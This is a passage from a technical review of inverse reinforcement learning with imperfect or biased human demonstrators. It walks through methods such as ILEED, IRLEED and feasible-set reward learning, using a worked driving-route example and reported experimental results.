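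This bias is harmful only because it matches the recorded actions exactly. With a large, representative sample, almost all the choices would fall outside the tiny interval, and the learner would estimate θ almost correctly. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong model usually can't give an exactly correct answer. Hong and colleagues show that the answer will be nearly correct if the model is close to the person's behaviour, the data are representative, and every difference in reward that matters has a clear effect on behaviour. Even then, a small error in the reward can lead to bad decisions in a new environment that amplifies it.

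### Evidence that better models help

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on D for particular biases. If a person is more short-sighted than the model assumes, for instance, the limit is proportional to the difference between the person's discount factor and the model's. These limits are too loose to use. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, the limit on D is 900, but D can never exceed 4.6 if the model gives every action a probability of at least 1%.

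In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, had wrong beliefs about how their actions worked, or were still learning the game. When D was small, so was the error in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate the combined recordings. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, its estimate of the pad's location steadily improved.

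This is encouraging but limited. The unknown reward was a single number in every experiment, which leaves much less room for ambiguity than a network that scores every state. The learner's model also moved directly towards the correct one, whereas a designer who adds a plausible bias can't be sure that it brings the model closer to how the person behaves. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong kind of bias can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour.

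### An error that more demonstrations cannot remove

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated what a demonstrator's mistakes cost when the learner takes the inferred reward to other environments. They assume a linear reward and a demonstrator whose behaviour follows the Boltzmann model for a reward close to the true one. This could be a driver who aims to save time but gives bridges slightly too much weight. Up to constant factors, the learner's suboptimality gap in any of the available environments is at most

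estimation error + ε

where ε is the demonstrator's own largest gap in those environments. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but ε stays the same however many there are. With enough data, the learner does about as well as the demonstrator, and nothing in the result promises that it will do better.

The same formula covers a learner that assumes the wrong rationality coefficient. In that case ε is at most proportional to the square of the relative error, so the upper bound is 25 times as large for an error of 50% as for an error of 10%. But the analysis only covers mistakes for which the same nearby reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. This can fail for a driver with wrong beliefs about particular roads, who may look fond of bridges in one city and fond of tunnels in another.

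The learner may have a second lasting error if it moves to an environment outside the available set, because some parts of the reward may not show up in any available environment. A suitable new environment can remove this error, so Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to ask for each demonstration. In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose the most informative maze each time needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The learner often chose mazes that had no route to any goal, because an expert who wanders at random there reveals that the other squares are all worth the same. These experts followed the assumed model exactly, so the experiments didn't measure the effect of errors in that model.

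### Acting without settling on one reward

If several rewards still fit, most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action or policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

In the three-route example, suppose petrol stations don't matter and the driver chooses perfectly. The driver's choice of A shows that neither kind of stretch, fast or scenic, counts more than twice as much as the other. If A closes, a robot has to choose between B, with three fast stretches, and C, with three scenic ones. The table gives the returns for the two extreme cases, with weights that add up to 1.

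| Robot's choice | Return if fast stretches count double | Return if scenic stretches count double | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1.5 on average | 1.5 on average | 0.5 on average |

A robot that used an arbitrary reward from the feasible set would usually favour B or C outright and risk a loss of 1. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the decision. It depends on the decision as well as the evidence. While A is open, the loss is zero because A is the best route under every reward that fits the evidence. When A closes, one more comparison can bring the loss back to zero, because the robot can safely take B if the driver says B is better than C.

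The calculation also shows when to stop and ask for more evidence, which is when even the most cautious choice risks too large a loss. But caution can also lead to poor policies, as in Breakout, where pessimistic estimates favoured a policy that never released the ball.

The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, so it depends on the model of the demonstrator. After the driver's mistaken trip along B, a robot that assumes perfect choices would guard against the wrong set of rewards. A designer can enlarge the set by allowing for mistakes up to some size without specifying their pattern, but a larger set gives weaker guarantees. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, every reward fits. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, whatever the robot then does, for some reward it will lose at least half of the most it could lose. When the only choice is between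 a bridge and a tunnel, a robot can match that bound by tossing a coin, without watching anyone drive.

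## What can several imperfect demonstrators reveal together?

It is hard to tell one driver's habits from their preferences, but comparing several drivers can help because they may not share the same habits. If one driver knows about a tunnel and another knows about a ring road, parts of their trips can be combined into a better route than either of them takes.

Pooling the trips loses this advantage. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, show that if everyone contributes the same number of trajectories, maximum entropy IRL on the pooled data earns only as much reward as the average demonstrator. That is not good enough when many of the demonstrators are unskilled, but sometimes it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Like-Minded Teachers* proves that if the demonstrators' rewards are random variations on one underlying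 reward, matching their average feature totals gives a nearly optimal policy, and no algorithm does better in the worst case.

A learner can estimate each person's skill if each demonstration is labeled with who gave it. If it is instead given an upper limit on each person's error, it can search for rewards under which no one's error exceeds their limit.

### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, which learns a policy rather than a reward. It assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same optimal policy π\*. In state s, person i follows it with probability ρᵢ(s) and otherwise picks one of the n actions at random:

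P(action a) = ρᵢ(s) × π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n

The skill ρᵢ(s) depends on which abilities the state requires and how much of each the person has. ILEED learns these abilities and the policy together by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions. If ρᵢ(s) is 1 for every person and state, ILEED reduces to behavioural cloning.

Suppose one driver takes the tunnel on 90% of trips through a two-road junction, and another takes it on 60%. If π\* always takes the tunnel, skills of 0.8 and 0.2 fit these rates. But if π\* takes the tunnel 90% of the time, skills of 1 and 0.25 fit them equally well. Beliaev and colleagues proved that only one policy fits if the learner knows which abilities each state requires and the states overlap enough in those abilities.

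In one experiment with ILEED, an agent had to complete three tasks in a row. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator had an average reward of 0.44, while ILEED's policy reached 0.70. When all three demonstrators were experts at all three tasks, ILEED did slightly worse than the demonstrators (0.89 against 0.94).

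ILEED also helped with human data. Six people of varying skill had steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of these people's data, ILEED succeeded 66% of the time and the best cloning method 62%. However, the two tied when they used everyone's data. In chess endgames, ILEED's skill estimates for five groups of players rose with the groups' ratings, from 0.921 to 0.933.

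ILEED's weakness is that it assumes errors are random. Suppose one driver takes the tunnel on 90% of trips and another always takes the bridge, and both make the same number of trips. If π\* takes the tunnel, the best ILEED can do is treat the bridge driver as random. The average loss is 0.33 for the tunnel driver and 0.69 for the bridge driver, or 1.02 in total. If π\* takes the bridge, ILEED can treat the bridge driver as perfect and the tunnel driver as random, for a total of 0.69. It therefore identifies the bridge driver as the expert, because it treats consistency as skill.

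*Imitating the Imperfect* replaces the random errors with a second policy. Each demonstrator mixes the optimal policy with a shared suboptimal one, in unknown proportions. The method estimates these proportions using a classifier that predicts which demonstrator took each action. This model fits both drivers perfectly, but it can't identify which policy is optimal, so an expert has to label at least one example. In continuous control tasks where the demonstrators acted optimally only 5% to 15% of the time, the method did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal data. The method still assumes that everyone's mistakes come from the same policy.

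### Estimating each person's bias

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, learns a reward and lets each person have a different view of it. The true weights are w, but person i acts on w + bᵢ, where bᵢ is the person's bias, and has their own rationality coefficient βᵢ. In a deterministic world,

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(βᵢ(w + bᵢ) · f)

IRLEED predicts each person's behaviour from its current estimates and compares the predicted feature totals with the observed ones. It adjusts bᵢ to reduce that person's mismatch and w to reduce the mismatch across all people, giving more influence to people with a higher βᵢ. If the predicted behaviour earns more than the person's actual behaviour under that person's own reward, IRLEED lowers βᵢ.

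The model can now treat the bridge driver as someone who overvalues bridges. However, the likelihood depends on the shared weights w and each driver's bias bᵢ only through their sum, so setting w to zero and giving everyone a separate reward fits just as well. To prevent this, the practical version of IRLEED penalises large biases. If three equally reliable drivers put weights of 2, 1 and 0 on bridges, a shared weight of 1, their average, minimises the sum of squared biases. Biases in different directions therefore cancel out, but a bias that everyone shares becomes part of the learned reward.

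The first test of IRLEED suited this assumption because the demonstrators' biases were random and averaged zero. In a grid world with five demonstrators, IRLEED did 30% better than maximum entropy IRL, averaged over 121 combinations of bias and noise. In Lunar Lander, three noisy and biased demonstrators averaged 46% of the best one's return. IRLEED reached 128% of the best demonstrator's return, while the same algorithm without the model of skill and bias reached 68%.

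IRLEED can also benefit from data that is nearly useless by itself. Its Space Invaders policy scored 768 when it learned from a simulated expert and 123 when it learned from recordings of human players, which didn't match the simulator's colours or frame rate. With both, it scored 910. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the learned reward only in the grid-world test, and they give no guarantee that IRLEED learns a better reward than ordinary IRL.

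### Limiting the error instead of modelling it

ILEED and IRLEED both depend on a description of how people make mistakes. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Poiani, Curti and colleagues, requires only a limit on how much return each imperfect demonstrator loses, along with demonstrations from one optimal expert.

Suppose two actions lead to the same place and have rewards between 0 and 1. If the optimal expert takes the first action, its reward r₁ is at least r₂, which leaves half of the possible reward pairs. If a weaker demonstrator takes the second action and loses at most 0.5 by doing so, then r₁ − r₂ is at most 0.5, which leaves three quarters of those pairs. A limit of 0.1 would leave only 19%. The weaker demonstrator's behaviour limits how much better the first action could be, which the expert's behaviour can't show.

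A weaker demonstrator is most informative when they act differently from the expert but do nearly as well. They add nothing if they copy the expert, or if the limit on how much worse they can do is so loose that it allows any loss.

Poiani and colleagues give three formulas for finding a limit without knowing the reward, one each for a demonstrator who plans with a different discount factor, optimises for different transition probabilities, or follows a policy close to the expert's. These limits can be very loose. If the true discount factor is 0.95 and the demonstrator uses 0.9, the discount-factor formula gives a limit of 20, which is the largest possible loss. The formula for a nearby policy is more useful. If the demonstrator departs from the expert's choice at most 5% of the time in every state, the limit is 2.

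Narrowing the set also takes more data. An earlier version of the work, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), proves that estimating the smaller set is at least as hard as estimating the set for one expert. It can be much harder when the weaker demonstrators rarely take some actions.

### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit εₖ, and a reward r is feasible if

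best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ, for every k

For each demonstrator, this amounts to one linear constraint for every alternative policy. To avoid listing all the policies, a linear program uses a value v(s) for each state, which must satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (average v of the next state), for every action a

The value v at the start is then at least the best possible return, so each demonstrator adds only one further constraint, that v at the start minus the demonstrator's return is at most εₖ. The scale of the reward must be fixed in advance, because otherwise a tiny reward would satisfy any limit.

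Without petrol stations, the three routes from the earlier example are A = (2, 2), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 3). They return 3.6, 3.0 and 2.4 under the true weights of (1, 0.8). One driver takes B and another takes C, and nobody takes A, the best route. To fix the scale, let the weights be non-negative and sum to 1.8. Route A then always returns 3.6, B returns 3w₁ and C returns 5.4 − 3w₁.

The driver who takes B actually loses 0.6, and the one who takes C loses 1.2. If we use these losses as the limits, B's return must be at least 3.0, so w₁ is at least 1, and C's return must be at least 2.4, so w₁ is at most 1. Only the true weights fit, and under them the best route is one that neither driver took.

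| Limit for the driver on B | Limit for the driver on C | Values of w₁ that fit | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | A |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 to 1.23 | A, B or C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | – |
| 0 | 2 | 1.2 to 1.23 | B |

Limits that are too large leave more rewards than necessary, but they keep the true one. With limits of 2, some of the remaining weights favour B or C, but by at most 0.1.

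Limits that are too small rule out the true reward. When both are 0.5, no weights fit, so the designer at least learns that something is wrong. The last row is more dangerous because the designer has mistaken the driver on B for an expert, but the other driver's limit is large enough that some weights still fit, so the mistake goes unnoticed. All of those weights are wrong, and a robot that uses them will take B. The true weights stay ruled out even if the designer adds more drivers.

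### When the feasible set gives the right answer

Kim and colleagues proved two results about how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of the best policy under any reward in the set. Both results assume that none of the limits is too small.

If some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, the shortfall is at most the difference between the mixture's behaviour and optimal behaviour, plus the weighted average of the demonstrators' limits. This is because a mixture loses no more than its members do on average, and a small change in its behaviour changes its return only slightly.

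The other result doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but they must vary enough that each wrong reward is ruled out by at least one of them. For example, setting w₁ = 1.3 gives wrong weights under which B is the best route. Under the true weights, the driver on C is already at their limit, with a return 1.2 below A's. The wrong weights leave A's return at 3.6 but lower C's to 1.5. This would put the driver over their limit, so their trip rules out those weights.

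This result depends on the demonstrators' limits as well as on coverage, although the abstract describes it as requiring "only sufficient coverage". To expose a wrong reward, a demonstrator must be close to their limit under some reward that makes the optimal policy best. If every limit is loose enough, no amount of variety rules out any reward.

### Twenty shortcuts and five tools

Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid world with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew one portal and otherwise moved normally. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. It also includes a version in which each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal.

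| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The feasible-set method combined knowledge spread over 20 people, while maximum entropy IRL hardly improved unless the demonstrators did. The comparison has two weaknesses. The maximum entropy method used β = 1 for everyone instead of estimating each person's skill as IRLEED does. The measure also gives a perfect score of 0 to a constant reward, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal.

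The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to learn a reward for solving arithmetic problems with five tools, such as "add" and "power". Each demonstrator knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test was whether the learned reward gave a higher score to a correct solution than to one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Averaged over all the numbers of demonstrators tested, the rate was 70% for the feasible-set method and 32% for maximum entropy IRL, which is worse than guessing.

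Part of this gain probably comes from extra information, because the feasible-set method also received a bad solution to each problem, with "unknown" in place of every tool. With five demonstrators, one writes the right tool on each line and four write "unknown". A method that fits frequencies with β = 1 therefore gives "unknown" a higher reward than the right tool, by log 4 ≈ 1.4. Comparing the demonstrators with the bad solution reverses the order, since only the demonstrators write the right tool.

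### Cases built to defeat the other methods

Kim and colleagues also built small problems in which the feasible set is almost exactly right but another method stays wrong by a constant amount.

Maximum entropy IRL can learn the wrong reward when one good demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and many bad ones always take the worse. The bad demonstrators have a declared limit of 1, the largest possible loss, so they don't constrain the reward, but their choices still count in the likelihood. If β = 1 for everyone and there are four bad demonstrators and one good one who is right 99% of the time, the better action makes up only about 20% of the data, so the method learns that it is worse. For any fixed positive values of β, enough bad demonstrators will produce the same error. Estimating skill wouldn't necessarily help, since ILEED mistakes consistent errors for expertise.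 However, the declared limits already identify the good demonstrator, so a likelihood method that ignored everyone with a limit of 1 would also get the right answer.

The argument against ranking methods such as T-REX uses an example with three actions and four demonstrators. A good demonstrator takes the best action, two middling ones nearly always take the second best, and a bad one takes the worst. The data contain three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the bad one. Two of these comparisons favour the second-best action, so the ranking loss gives that action all of the reward.

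This example leaves out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the middling ones. A full ranking would include them, and minimising the same loss would then give all of the reward to the best action. The example therefore shows only that T-REX can be misled by a few correct comparisons when others are missing. Ranking also requires someone to judge who is better overall, which makes little sense for 20 people who each know a different shortcut.

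### Choosing the limits and the reward

In practice, a designer may not know how much return a demonstrator loses. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits on this loss and gradually lowering them, while watching performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. This needs some independent measure of performance. Their version for neural networks penalises violations instead of forbidding them, so it returns a reward even when the limits contradict each other, and a designer has to check the penalties to notice the problem. Both of their experiments used a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, which suggests that the method can work without individual estimates.

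Even correct limits leave degenerate rewards, such as a constant one. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that maximises

average return of the demonstrators − return of a baseline policy

where the baseline is a policy that the designer believes to be much worse, such as random behaviour. This rules out a constant reward whenever some feasible reward separates the two. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* uses the centre of the feasible set instead. Another possibility is to declare a minimum loss as well as a maximum, as in *Reward Compatibility* (2025). A minimum above zero excludes constant rewards, since they imply that nobody loses anything.

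Kim and colleagues also propose a penalty on actions that no demonstrator took. This can defeat the purpose of combining demonstrations from imperfect people. In the three-route example, nobody took A, the best route, so the penalty would count against it. With the exact limits of 0.6 and 1.2, no weights would fit.

The choice of baseline matters most when the demonstrators share a habit. If every driver takes the bridge although the tunnel is better, accurate limits keep rewards that favour the tunnel in the feasible set. But with a random baseline, the selection rule ranks a reward that penalises the tunnel above them, for the same reason that D-REX does.
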